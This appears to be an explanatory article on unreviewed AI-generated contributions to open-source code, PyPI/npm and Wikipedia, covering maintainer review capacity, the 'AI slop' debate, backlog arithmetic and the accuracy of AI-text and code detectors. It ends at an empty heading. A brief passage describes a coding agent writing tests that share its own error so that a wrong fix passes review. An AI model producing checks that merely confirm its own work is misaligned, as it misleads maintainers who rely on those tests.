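# Unchecked AI-written contributions to open-source code, package registries and Wikipedia

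## What are the code and knowledge commons, and who checks what goes into them?

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, use, change and pass on under the terms of a licence. Much of it grows through changes that outsiders send in. Wikipedia grows in a similar way: volunteers write it, and almost anyone can edit it. Both are examples of a commons, a resource that many people use and maintain together. (Garrett Hardin's classic example was a shared pasture, and his argument with Elinor Ostrom's work over whether users must ruin such a resource has carried over to code.)

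A language model can write a plausible bug fix or encyclopedia paragraph in seconds, and a coding agent (an AI system that edits code and runs tests with little human help) can also submit the fix. Somebody still has to check whether the fix works or the paragraph is true. Who checks, and when, depends a good deal on where the contribution goes.

In an invented example, a library (a reusable piece of code) for calendar calculations treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, so it counts 29 days in February 1900 instead of 28. In the Gregorian calendar, a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year but 1900 was not. A user notices the error and wants to fix it.

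### A change to an open-source project

The library's code is on GitHub, a website that hosts open-source projects. The user cannot change it there, because only the project's maintainers can accept changes. According to Open Source Guides' *Why contribute to open source?*, maintainers usually also guide the project's direction and organization.

She needs nobody's permission to start, though. Following the steps in GitHub's *Contributing to open source*, she makes a fork, which is her own copy of the project, and corrects the faulty line there. Then she opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her change into the original. The maintainers see a "diff", which shows the lines she removed and added. If the project has automated checks, such as the tests, trial builds and code scanning listed in GitHub's *About pull requests*, they run on her version. A maintainer reads the diff, comments on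 particular lines, may ask for a rewrite, and then either merges the change or closes the request. The Open Source Guides warn newcomers that even an active project may never answer, and that many projects receive more requests than they have people to handle.

Review before merging is a convention that GitHub does not impose. A project can turn on a rule that blocks merges until a set number of reviewers have approved the change, but according to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the rule does not apply to the project's administrators by default. Approving a change takes one click, which records that someone approved it but not how carefully they checked it. A merged pull request is therefore good evidence that someone with permission to merge it accepted it, but weaker evidence that anyone tested it.

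### A package on a registry

Most of the library's users get the merged fix only after a maintainer uploads the new version to a package registry, a public service such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Developers use a single command to install the library from the registry as a package, which is a bundled version of the code.

PyPI publishes packages without human review. Hopper (2026), in *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person*, points out that every upload is final as soon as the file arrives, with no draft stage. Packages don't have to come from a project with reviewers, so anyone with an account can publish code that no one else has read. Under PyPI's *Terms of Service* (2025), the uploader is solely responsible for the content, while the Python Software Foundation, the organization behind PyPI, keeps the right to refuse or remove it. Some automatic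 checks run at upload, but the ones PyPI (2026) recently added concern format, namely whether the file follows the packaging standards or whether its version number exceeds 128 characters, and would not catch an error in the code such as a wrong leap-year rule.

PyPI probably receives too many files for people to read them all before they are published. PyPI (2025) counted more than 130,000 new projects and 3.9 million new files in 2025, or over 10,000 files a day. According to Hopper, it relies on one full-time safety engineer, a handful of volunteer administrators and outsiders who report problems. In 2025 they dealt with more than 2,000 reports of malware (software built to do harm), 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day.

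That is quick, but the time is counted only from when somebody reports a problem. In July 2025 attackers tricked four maintainers into giving up their login details and uploaded two malicious versions of num2words, a Python package. The files were on PyPI for hours before anyone reported them, and people who installed the package during that time got the malicious code.

The npm registry works on a larger scale and now does some of its checking before release. In April 2026 GitHub, which runs npm, said the registry received over 30,000 packages a day, hundreds of them containing malicious code. A program scanned every package, and people looked only at the ones it flagged. Since July 2026, npm has scanned each package before anyone can install it. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) gives a typical delay of about five minutes, after which npm publishes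 the package, blocks it or holds it for a person to review before release. But the scanner is looking for malicious code, not honest mistakes like the one in the calendar library.

### An edit to Wikipedia

Suppose someone reading Wikipedia's article on the Gregorian calendar adds a sentence saying that Britain adopted the calendar in 1752. Unless administrators have restricted the article, readers can see the sentence as soon as she publishes it. Any review comes later, from other volunteers who look through recent changes or watch articles they care about, and any of them can undo the edit.

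Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, other people must be able to check that a claim comes from a reliable published source, and an editor's own certainty that it is true does not count. Whoever adds material must cite a source that directly supports it if it is a quotation or if others have challenged it or are likely to. If a needed citation is missing, another editor may delete the sentence, or mark it "citation needed" and wait. Editors should remove unsourced contentious claims about living people immediately.

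A footnote to the policy says that once an editor has supplied a source in good faith, anyone who wants to remove the material has to say specifically what is wrong with it. This is ordinary courtesy between people who have read their sources, but it also means that a reference can take seconds to add and much longer to refute, because the checker has to find the book, find the passage and compare it with the sentence. A good automated test would catch the leap-year bug in a moment, while someone generally has to read the source to check the sentence about 1752.

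### The people who do the checking

Wikipedia's checkers are overwhelmingly volunteers. Open source is more mixed, since some companies pay employees to maintain the projects they depend on. Still, in a survey of over 300 maintainers by the company Tidelift, 60% described themselves as unpaid hobbyists and only 13% earned most or all of their income from the work, according to Security Magazine's *Over half of maintainers unaware of new security standards initiatives*. The share of reviewing done by hobbyists may be lower, because one paid maintainer may review far more pull requests than a hobbyist does. But a small project may have no paid maintainer at all, and the Open Source Initiative's *Maintainer Month 2026* (2026) notes that small teams or individuals maintain many of the projects that modern infrastructure depends on.

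These people were under strain before AI coding tools existed. Nadia Eghbal's *Working in Public* (2020) documented that maintainers were already under-resourced, according to *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026). In the survey behind Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*, 44% of maintainers cited burnout as a reason for quitting or considering it, and 38% cited poor pay.

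Bad contributions are not new either. In GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, Ashley Wolf recalls that Mozilla and GNOME, two long-established open-source projects, built formal sorting systems because most incoming bug reports needed filtering before developers spent time on them. Automated scanning tools were also producing waves of security reports for maintainers to review well before language models could write them.

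### Who wrote it, who checked it, and is it wrong?

People arguing about AI contributions often treat three questions as one: whether AI wrote the contribution, whether anyone checked it, and whether it is wrong. The calendar library shows that answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

Suppose the contributor asks a coding agent for the repair. She then reads every changed line, explains in her own words what the code should do, and adds a regression test, which fails on the old code and passes on the new, so that the error will be noticed if it returns. Baltes and colleagues use a very similar case as their model of a good AI-assisted contribution. Because a person has checked the fix and it is correct, a maintainer has no more reason to worry about it than about one typed by hand.

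Now suppose the agent's code makes an exception for years ending in 00 but leaves out the rule about 400. The contributor submits it without looking, a tired maintainer merges it, and the library now gives February 2000 only 28 days. People usually fear this kind of case, where AI-written code is unchecked and wrong. But the same agent could also have produced the correct rule, and the code would have worked even though nobody checked it. Only the first version does damage, but both are unverified contributions, meaning that neither the submitter nor a reviewer checked them for correctness.

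Checking can also fail. If the agent writes the tests along with the fix, both may wrongly treat February 2000 as having 28 days. The test then passes, and the maintainer, seeing no failures, merges the error. Baltes and colleagues warn that generated tests can be based on the same mistaken assumptions as the code they are meant to test.

All of this can happen without AI. The Wikipedia editor typed 1752 from memory without giving a source, and nobody checked it. She happened to be right, but 1751, the year Parliament passed the act, would have looked just as credible on the page. Even a second editor who consulted a history book could confuse the date of the act with the date of the change and leave the wrong year in place. The sentence would then be false even though one person wrote it and another checked it.

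Whether AI wrote a contribution, whether anyone checked it, and whether it is correct are separate questions that need different evidence. A contributor's statement that she used AI is evidence about authorship, while test logs and review comments are evidence about checking. To learn whether the contribution is correct, someone has to run the code on the right cases or read the source. A count of AI-written pull requests does not show how many are bad, and a maintainer may close a flawless pull request because the project does not want the feature.

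### What "AI slop" means

In much of the public argument, people use the blunter word "slop". *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) traces it back to about 1400 and to Old English words for dung and slime. It later came to mean animal feed, and in the 2010s users of anonymous web forums applied it to films and other culture they thought lazily made. People then began using it for AI-generated pictures. In 2025 the Cambridge Dictionary added a sense covering very low-quality internet content, "especially when it is created by artificial intelligence".

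The most useful definition for present purposes comes from Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, who give AI slop three typical properties:

- **Superficial competence:** the material appears to have taken real skill, but there is little substance underneath. Their example is the AI-written office memo with good grammar.
- **Asymmetric effort:** making it took far less work than the same thing would have taken without AI.
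- **Mass producibility:** people can turn it out in bulk, for a digital system that spreads it widely.

Kommers and colleagues offer these as features that most slop has in common, and they doubt that anyone will ever define the category sharply. Being wrong is not one of the features. A reviewer can look for superficial competence in the contribution itself, but she mostly can't see the effort behind it. A tidy forty-line fix looks the same whether its author spent an afternoon on it or ten seconds.

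People contest the term "AI slop" partly because it passes judgement on whatever it describes. Kommers and colleagues themselves argue against using it as a dismissal. They say AI slop meets demand for niche material that nobody could afford to make before, and that critics have looked down on popular culture in the past and later changed their minds. Li and Banks summarize the opposing view, which is that this defence neglects hidden social harms and the damage to creative communities. The debate is mainly about pictures and videos. An aesthetic defence doesn't help much with a pull request, which has to fix the problem it was meant to fix.

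Audiences also disagree about what counts as slop. Li and Banks analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop" and found some users defending good AI content as something separate. They included this disagreement in their definition, calling slop "audience-contested". Their sample came from six forums mostly concerned with social media and AI mishaps, so it is weak evidence for how software maintainers use the word. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) wrote in their labelling guide for *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* that recognizing a text as AI-written does not make it slop, and that human writing can be sloppy too.

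Even specialists can disagree about whether the same software reports are slop. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, an open-source project that has received many AI-assisted security reports. In October 2026 he described reports that were accurate but often hundreds of lines long, convoluted and repetitive. Stenberg does not call them slop, because they identify real problems. Baltes and colleagues do not dispute that the bugs are real, but they apply the word to the reports' verbosity because the extra length takes up reviewers' time without helping them judge the finding.

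## Why does checking fall behind when writing becomes cheap?

A maintainer of the calendar library might have a few hours a week to review other people's code. The number depends on her job, family and patience, and a contributor's coding agent changes none of these but only helps the contributor produce more for her to read. As writing gets easier, people submit more while the hours for review stay roughly the same, and at some point work arrives faster than anyone can check it.

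### A backlog in numbers

As an invented example, suppose a project receives 15 pull requests a week, each takes an hour to review, and the maintainers have 20 hours a week between them. They finish every week with five hours to spare. Then submissions double to 30. The maintainers can still review only 20, so the backlog grows by ten a week and reaches 100 after ten weeks. If they review in order, someone who submits a fix at that point will wait about five weeks for an answer.

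If S submissions arrive each week, each takes h hours to review and the maintainers have H hours a week, they can review H/h submissions, and the backlog grows by S − H/h a week whenever that number is positive. Going from 15 submissions a week to 20 only uses up the maintainers' spare time, but at 21 a backlog forms and grows every week. Even if submissions fell back to 15 after the tenth week, the maintainers would have only five spare hours a week for the backlog and would need another 20 weeks to clear it. Longer pull requests make the backlog grow faster. If each review takes an hour and a quarter, the maintainers can do 16 a week instead of 20, and the backlog after ten weeks is 140.

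Real queues rarely keep growing at a steady rate, because people adjust to the backlog. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) applies Goldratt's theory of constraints to code review: speeding up a step that isn't the bottleneck does not raise overall output. But the figures it cites, from the vendor Faros AI, only partly fit the theory. Teams that used AI heavily spent 91% longer on reviews, as expected, but they also merged 98% more pull requests, which they could not have done if review had been a hard limit.

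A team can merge more code with the same reviewers if they check each change less closely. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from one fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

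The company did not undo a larger share of its changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though He and colleagues warn that such counts miss slower damage. The company could also expect its employees to keep reviewing, whereas H also falls when volunteers stop.

### The cost of finding a useful contribution

The formula S − H/h does not include quality, so thirty excellent pull requests a week would swamp the invented project as much as thirty bad ones. Quality does affect how many hours of reviewing it takes to find each useful contribution, which is h divided by the useful share. At one hour per review, maintainers spend six hours for every useful submission if one in six is useful, and 20 hours if one in 20 is.

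The two proportions come from the curl project, which used to pay for reports of security flaws. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* that the share of valid reports fell from roughly one in six to one in twenty or thirty. (The hour per check is a convenient round number; according to GitHub, each report took hours to validate.) A project with 20 hours a week for checking would go from finding about three useful contributions a week to one. Fourteen extra useless submissions for every useful one are enough to cause this, even if the good contributors neither leave nor get worse.

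An hour per submission is also only an average, and review times vary widely. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) analysed 33,707 pull requests by coding agents. Maintainers merged 28.3% of them instantly, while others received feedback that called for judgement and were then abandoned. Bad submissions can also be quick to reject. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), projects closed rejected pull requests faster for every agent but one than they did for humans. Time until closing is not the same as time spent working, but quick rejections could save maintainers a lot of time. If the maintainers in the example could dismiss 15 of their 30 weekly submissions in a minute each, they would need just over 15 hours a week, and no backlog would form. They would have to recognize poor submissions at a glance to do this.

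### What effort used to show

For a long time, contributing to an open-source project took work, and that work filtered for people who had engaged with the project. GitHub's Ashley Wolf describes how, in the days of mailing lists, would-be contributors had to subscribe, read along until they understood the project's habits, format their patches correctly and explain why the changes mattered. This didn't guarantee good code. It also kept out people who might have had something to offer, and many projects worked to lower the barrier well before AI. Mitchell Hashimoto, a developer who has built a tool for vouching for contributors, says in a passage quoted in *Vouch GitHub Action to handle AI slop and low-quality comments and PRs* that for over 20 years, the effort of understanding a codebase and making a change was enough of a filter for his projects.

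Economists would call that effort a signal, an observable sign of something a reviewer can't see directly. A signal is useful only if people who lack the hidden quality find it harder to produce. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 contributors are careful and 50 are careless. If 45 of the careful ones and only five of the careless ones write a clear description of their change, nine out of ten clear descriptions come from careful people, so a reviewer has good reason to trust them. Now suppose everyone gets a language model and, though nobody has become more careless, 45 of the careless contributors also send a clear description. Half the clear descriptions now come from careless people, the same as their share of all contributors, so a clear description no longer helps the reviewer tell who was careful.

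*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review about what would make a newcomer's AI-written pull request credible. About 82% gave a lot of weight to a professional response to the first round of feedback, and 81% to evidence of testing beyond "it works for me". Only 23% gave a lot of weight to an active GitHub profile, and 21% to a stated wish to keep contributing. Respondents valued behaviour during the review, some of which is hard to fake without understanding the change. But a reviewer sees how someone responds to feedback only after giving some, so she has already spent part of the time that the old signals used to save her.

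Even when code passed its automated tests, respondents were less willing to accept it without further explanation if AI had written it. For a refactor (a reorganization of code that should leave its behaviour the same), 52% said they would probably accept a human-written version without asking for further explanation if it passed its tests, compared with 20% for an AI-written one. The true gap may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about explanation from a human.

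Of the 128 usable answers to a question about unequal effort, 57% described putting more effort into a review when the contributor had visibly made an effort too. Mentors quoted by Afroz and colleagues say a beginner's mistakes used to show where she was confused, so they could help, and correcting those mistakes felt worthwhile because she was learning. When a model hides the gaps in her understanding, mentors can't tell what she knows.

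Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the database engine Apache DataFusion, used to put newcomers first because the project needed people to write code and helping them learn was an investment. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026), he says that people can now generate far more code than they can review, that his comments often get what look like unedited AI replies within minutes, and that long-standing contributors may wait weeks for his review. He now plans to favour people who use the software, people who have contributed before, changes that others have already approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable record elsewhere. The last criterion is close to the kind of evidence Rahman's respondents rated lowest, but Lamb can check it before he starts reading. He admits that his approach leaves newcomers with a chicken-and-egg problem.

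### Why people submit so much

AI makes contributions easy to write, and people have a reason to send them to strangers' projects. Neil Alexander, a maintainer, calls successful contributions "a kind of currency" in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV* (2026). GitHub shows contributors' pictures on a project's page and a graph of daily activity on each person's profile, and recruiters look at both. Alexander describes someone with almost no activity on GitHub since late 2018 who sent his project three pull requests correcting spelling and grammar in code comments. Anthropic's model Claude had made the corrections and was listed as co-author. The changes were correct and harmless, but Alexander concluded that the pull requests had nothing to do with his project and closed all three without comment.

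He suspects a similar motive behind some of the security reports he receives, since the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities traditionally credits whoever reported each one. Bounties add a financial motive. If a project pays $500 for a valid report, and a hasty report has a one-in-twenty chance of being valid, the hasty report earns $25 on average. That is very little for a day's work but a lot for five minutes with a chatbot. The sender doesn't count the hour that a maintainer spends on the report. A student whose course requires a merged pull request has a similar incentive, but her reward is a grade.

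It is harder to say how common such motives are. Afroz and colleagues collected 24 Reddit threads, 12 blog posts and 13 discussions from a mailing list for open-source mentors, and sorted the complaints into six themes: volume, poor quality, contributors who appear once and vanish, incentives, exhaustion among maintainers and mentors, and projects closing themselves off. People on Reddit blamed a tight job market and padded résumés, and one feared that attackers were building up realistic profiles to use later. But only one of the 19 passages about incentives came from the mentors' list, where volume was the main complaint. Most of this evidence is guesswork by maintainers and onlookers about other people's reasons, and Alexander attributes his suspicion to "the cynical part of me".

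Wolf, of GitHub, and Lamb both think most contributors mean well, and Wolf adds that wanting to learn or to be noticed is neither new nor wrong. But a backlog forms whatever the motives, because thirty unchecked pull requests a week take as many hours to review whether they come from thirty well-meaning people or from one person who sends them all for his CV.

### Is this a tragedy of the commons?

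Individually sensible choices can ruin a shared resource. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) illustrates this with an example from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd, in which herdsmen share a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal receives all the proceeds from selling it, which Hardin writes as nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, because all the herdsmen share it. So he keeps adding animals, and so do the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten herdsmen share a pasture so crowded that an extra animal does two units of damage. Its owner gains 1 and loses 0.2, so he is better off by 0.8, but the group as a whole is worse off by 1.

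Baltes and colleagues argue that AI slop in software has the same structure. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reviewers' time and expertise are limited, and all contributors draw on the same supply.
2. AI makes a contribution cheap to generate, but somebody with the right expertise still has to check it.
3. The contributor gets the credit, while reviewers, maintainers and later users bear the cost of the checking and of any mistakes.
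4. Each contributor therefore has a reason to keep submitting, even when the total is more than reviewers can check.
5. Reviewers under time pressure miss defects, because generated code tends to look correct, and the damage spreads to the codebase, to tutorials that beginners copy, and to reviewers' trust in contributors.

The conclusion is that a project that does nothing about this risks exhausting its reviewers. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, provides much of the evidence. It analysed 1,154 posts on Reddit and Hacker News, including one about a team of six reviewers who faced 30 pull requests a day. But the study covers discussions in which developers used the phrase "AI slop", so the posts are good evidence of what annoys people and weak evidence of how many projects are in trouble. The first four premises depend little on the posts because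 they follow from the arithmetic above and the way credit works. The fifth needs evidence, and in the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewing got thinner without any visible rise in reversed changes.

Code, unlike grass, isn't used up when people share it, and a million people can copy the calendar library without changing it. Baltes and colleagues mostly avoid this problem with the comparison by treating reviewers' capacity as the scarce resource, since an hour spent on one pull request is no longer available for the others. That capacity renews each week, much as grass grows back, provided that the reviewers have not given up. According to one message that Afroz and colleagues quote from the mentors' list, several groups within the Python community were taking a year off because of burnout.

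Hardin's essay also discusses pollution, which is a closer parallel than the pasture because people put something into a commons instead of taking something out. A factory owner discharges waste because his share of the harm is smaller than the cost of cleaning it. An unchecked pull request is rather like that, since the contributor could test it first but it's less work to let the maintainer find out. Hardin's remedy was to use laws or taxes to make treating the waste cheaper for the polluter than dumping it. A rule that contributors must show their tests before anyone reads their code works on the same principle. Software is worse off than the pasture in one respect, because someone who has never used a library loses nothing if its maintainers quit, whereas Hardin's herdsman suffers a little from the overgrazing.

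A herdsman cannot turn away his neighbour's cattle, but a software project can refuse contributions. Projects usually accept pull requests from outsiders, but maintainers can close them unread, and since early 2026 GitHub has let projects restrict pull requests to approved collaborators or switch them off altogether. Ruin is therefore not inevitable for software projects, but Afroz and colleagues warn that a project that closes itself to outsiders may look stable for years while it runs out of the newcomers who would have become its next maintainers. Wikipedia is closer to the herdsmen's shared pasture, because it reviews edits after they are published.

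Elinor Ostrom replied to Hardin that there are many options between leaving a shared resource open to everyone and closing it off. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she documented communities that had sustained shared resources by making and enforcing their own rules, without relying solely on private ownership or control from above. According to the Wikipedia article *Tragedy of the commons*, resources open to everyone may collapse from overuse, but many communities with regulated access have used theirs prudently. Ostrom drew eight design principles from such cases. The resource has clear boundaries, the rules suit local conditions, and the people who live under the rules help to write them. Someone monitors what happens, penalties start small and grow, and there is a way to settle disputes. Outside authorities respect the community's right to organize, and larger bodies handle problems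 too big for one group.

Baltes and colleagues turn each principle into a proposal for software. The first would require every contribution to include evidence before a reviewer looks at it. Some principles are easier to transfer than others. Ostrom's communities were often local, whereas a pull request can come from a stranger who will never return and has little reason to care about a penalty.

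The remaining objection is that AI may speed up reviewing as well as writing. If an AI reviewer halved the time the maintainers in our invented example spend on each pull request, they could handle 40 a week instead of 20, and the backlog would disappear and return only if submissions passed 40. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) tested for such an effect across 3,937 Python projects by comparing 689 maintainers who had begun using GitHub's Copilot reviewer with 1,902 who had not. Pull requests from human accounts merged slightly faster with the AI reviewer, with about a 4% higher chance of merging at any given moment. The maintainers who used it also reviewed about 10% more pull requests.

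Xu and colleagues interpret that increase as a heavier burden, but it could also mean that the tool let people get more done, or that maintainers who expected a rush adopted it sooner. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) point towards the last explanation, since rising volume led developers to try AI review. The same study found that 89% of developers check whether an AI reviewer's comments are valid, which uses up some of the time saved.

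Baltes and colleagues answer that better models may reduce the human time each contribution needs, but as long as a person has to check any part of it, total checking time still grows with the number of contributions. That is true, but how much it matters depends on how short each check becomes. At five minutes each, the invented maintainers could handle 240 pull requests a week. Where a project lets software approve routine changes without human review, as the company in He and colleagues' study had begun to do, those changes take no reviewer time.

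## How can anyone tell that AI wrote a contribution?

A maintainer who wants to require more of AI-written pull requests has to know which ones they are. She can infer it from how a contribution looks and how it arrived, which needs nobody's cooperation but sometimes leads her to accuse the wrong person. Or she can rely on declarations from the contributor and the tools, which involve no accusation but can be left out.

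### Names, signatures and habits

AI authorship is easiest to identify when a coding agent works under its own account. For *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*, Andrew Nesbitt (2026) searched a year of commits (saved changes to a project's code) in 5,682 GitHub repositories behind widely used packages. About 4,650 of the 589,798 commits carried the name of a known agent, and nearly all of those (4,613) came from GitHub's Copilot. Claude, Cursor, Codex and Amazon Q had 25 between them. That count is a poor measure of how many people use those four tools, because such tools often run on a developer's own computer and commit under the developer's name.

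The author's name on a commit is also easy to change, because Git, the program that records commits, takes it from a setting that anyone can edit. A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. The contributor signs the commit with a private key, and GitHub checks the signature against the public key on her account. But an agent running on her computer with access to her key can sign commits too, so the signature is good evidence of whose key was used but doesn't show whether she or the agent wrote the change.

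According to Rahman and colleagues, when no name identifies the AI, reviewers look at the description, the tests, the commit history, the contributor's replies and any sign that a person adapted the code by hand. An account's behaviour across projects also helps. An account that opens pull requests in ten unrelated projects within an hour is almost certainly automated, though people could write scripts to do that long before language models existed.

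On Wikipedia, the best clues are traces of the chatbot left in the article. An offer to expand the section further, for example, shows that the editor pasted in a chatbot's reply. ChatGPT also adds a tracking tag to many of the links it supplies, and the tag often remains in a footnote. The tag shows that the link came from ChatGPT, but the editor may have read the source and written the sentence herself.

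Habits of style are weaker evidence. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to explain how they recognized one another's prose. The models associated GPT with hedged claims and aphorisms, Gemini with stock clichés and invented quotations, and Claude with spaces around its dashes. Plenty of people also hedge and put spaces around their dashes, so a single habit proves almost nothing, and a detector has to combine many of them.

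### How a detector works

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so a detector can use one to score the tokens in any text. AI-written text tends to contain more high-probability tokens than human writing, so the detector averages the scores and flags any text above a threshold. But some passages, such as the licence notice at the top of a source file, are predictable whoever writes them.

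To build other detectors, developers collect texts they know were written by people or by AI and train a model to tell the two apart. Pangram, a commercial detector, works this way.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, combined the two ideas for code. They took one model and trained two add-ons for it, one on AI-written files and one on human-written files. Each token then gets a score:

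score = log(probability with the AI add-on) − log(probability with the human add-on)

To use invented numbers, a long variable name might have a probability of 0.08 with the AI add-on and 0.02 with the human one. It is then four times as likely in AI-written code, so its score is log 4, or about 1.4. The word "return" might have a probability of 0.9 with both, which gives a score of zero, so tokens that anyone would have written don't affect the result. Because every token has its own score, the program can also flag particular lines instead of judging the whole file at once.

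The newest method is to ask a general-purpose model whether AI wrote a text. Desai and colleagues gave models a single text and a prompt, with no web search or samples to compare. In 2024 this worked little better than chance on prose, with GPT-4o right 55% of the time. The best models of late 2026 are right about 94% of the time.

### How often detectors are wrong about prose

A detector's true-positive rate is the share of AI texts it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of human texts it wrongly flags.

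Pangram, a commercial detector, and general-purpose AI models are both now very good at detecting prose that AI wrote from start to finish. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught about 97% of such texts. Of 9,687 English documents written by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but the general-purpose models did as well as its product. They can also be cheaper. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and would cost $376 at Pangram's standard price.

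*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also reports that neither Pangram nor its competitor GPTZero wrongly flagged any of 200 human texts from a collection that includes Wikipedia pages. This test is much smaller, and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would still have about a one in seven chance of flagging none of the 200.

Texts that mix human and AI writing are harder to identify. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized 96.5% of the fully AI-written documents in a smaller sample, but only 81% of those in which AI had written up or polished a person's ideas. Some of the misses depend on what counts as AI-written, since the lightest edits in one of the collections changed about 2% of the words. A Wikipedia editor who asks a chatbot to fix her grammar may produce this kind of text.

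The error rates also depend on what the user counts as a positive result, since Pangram and GPTZero can both label a text "mixed" as well as "AI" or "human". In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero rarely labeled human essays "AI", but its false-positive rate rose tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" results and accepted less confident ones. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared the two detectors on 1,000 news articles, again counting "mixed" as AI, and found 118 disagreements. In 108 of them, an older version of Pangram classified the article as AI and GPTZero classified it as human. The articles' true origin is unknown, so nobody knows which detector was right.

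Detectors may be more likely to wrongly flag formal writing than casual writing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), scores from both detectors rose with the share of academic vocabulary and long words, with correlations of about 0.3. These correlations are modest, and a higher score may still fall below the threshold for a flag. But encyclopedia articles use many such words, so a detector's accuracy on news or fiction may not carry over to them.

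Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) describes a more direct test. The organization, which supports university classes that edit Wikipedia, ran the detector Pangram on years of old student work and got no hits on work from before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Even so, its instructors use a flag to start a conversation with the student. Some flags came from AI text that was already in the article when the student began editing, so even a correct flag doesn't show that the student used AI.

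The models that recognize AI prose are also good at identifying human writers. Desai and colleagues took posts from a Reddit forum for C++ programmers, and Fable 5.2 named the user who wrote them 79% of the time from a single comment. Many Wikipedia editors and open-source contributors use pseudonyms, and a project that runs their writing through such a model could unintentionally find out who they are.

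### How often detectors are wrong about code

Code gives a detector fewer clues than prose because the programming language and the project's conventions determine many of the tokens. A model that fills in part of an existing file also tends to copy the names and layout of the human code around it.

Xu, Liu and colleagues tested detectors set to flag 1% of human-written files. The best earlier detector caught 36% of files containing AI-written code, and their own caught 48%. The detectors that only measure predictability caught less than 1%, no better than flagging files at random.

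Those averages combine very different results for whole files and small changes. Given one AI file and one human file, the best earlier detector scored the AI file higher about 95% of the time if AI had written all of it, but 57% of the time if AI had only filled gaps in a human file. Random guessing would get 50%. Most bug fixes are small changes to existing files. The new detector's false alarm rate stayed steady on real code, at between 0.55% and 0.81% across 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022.

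*Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) reports that two dedicated detectors scored 50% accuracy on a test that was half human code and half AI code. They labelled almost everything AI, so they caught every AI sample but also flagged nearly all the human code, and the accuracy figure alone does not show that they were useless for telling the two apart. Djire blames the detectors' age, but the test used code from tools that were current in about 2023, so this looks more like a failure on unfamiliar code than on newer models. The test was also small, with 18 human-written programs. General-purpose models varied widely on it. GPT-5-mini did well, while Claude Sonnet 5, without further guidance, was right between 33% and 71% of the time, depending on which tool had written the code.

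### Why a good detector can be wrong about most of its flags

Even when a detector's error rates are known, the chance that a flagged text was written by AI depends on how common AI writing is among the texts checked. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and someone runs it on 10,000 articles.

For example, a detector might flag 90% of AI-written articles and 1% of human-written ones. If 10% of 10,000 articles are AI-written, it flags 900 of the 1,000 AI articles and 90 of the 9,000 human ones, so about 91% of its flags are right. If only 1% are AI-written, it flags 90 of the 100 AI articles and 99 of the 9,900 human ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong, even though its error rates haven't changed.

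This problem nearly disappears at the rates Desai and colleagues measured for Gemini on English prose. At 1% prevalence, Gemini would flag about 97 articles correctly and one wrongly. But a code detector that catches 48% of AI-involved files and wrongly flags 1% of human ones would, at the same prevalence, flag 48 files correctly and 99 wrongly. A maintainer who rejected every flagged file would mostly be rejecting people's own work, and would still let through more than half of the AI-involved files.

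Researchers who want to know how common AI writing is don't need to know which flags are wrong. They can correct the total:

estimated share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

In the second example, the detector flags 189 of 10,000 articles, or 1.89%. Subtracting 1% leaves 0.89%, and dividing by 0.89 gives 1%, the true share. However, the estimate depends on both rates being accurate. If the false-positive rate on these particular articles were 2%, the same 189 flags would give an estimate slightly below zero, and the sensible conclusion would be that the detector had found no evidence of AI writing. Such an error can distort any detector-based estimate of AI text on Wikipedia, particularly a low one. The formula also assumes that every article is either AI-written or human-written, so it doesn't account for mixed texts.

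### The Stack Overflow dispute

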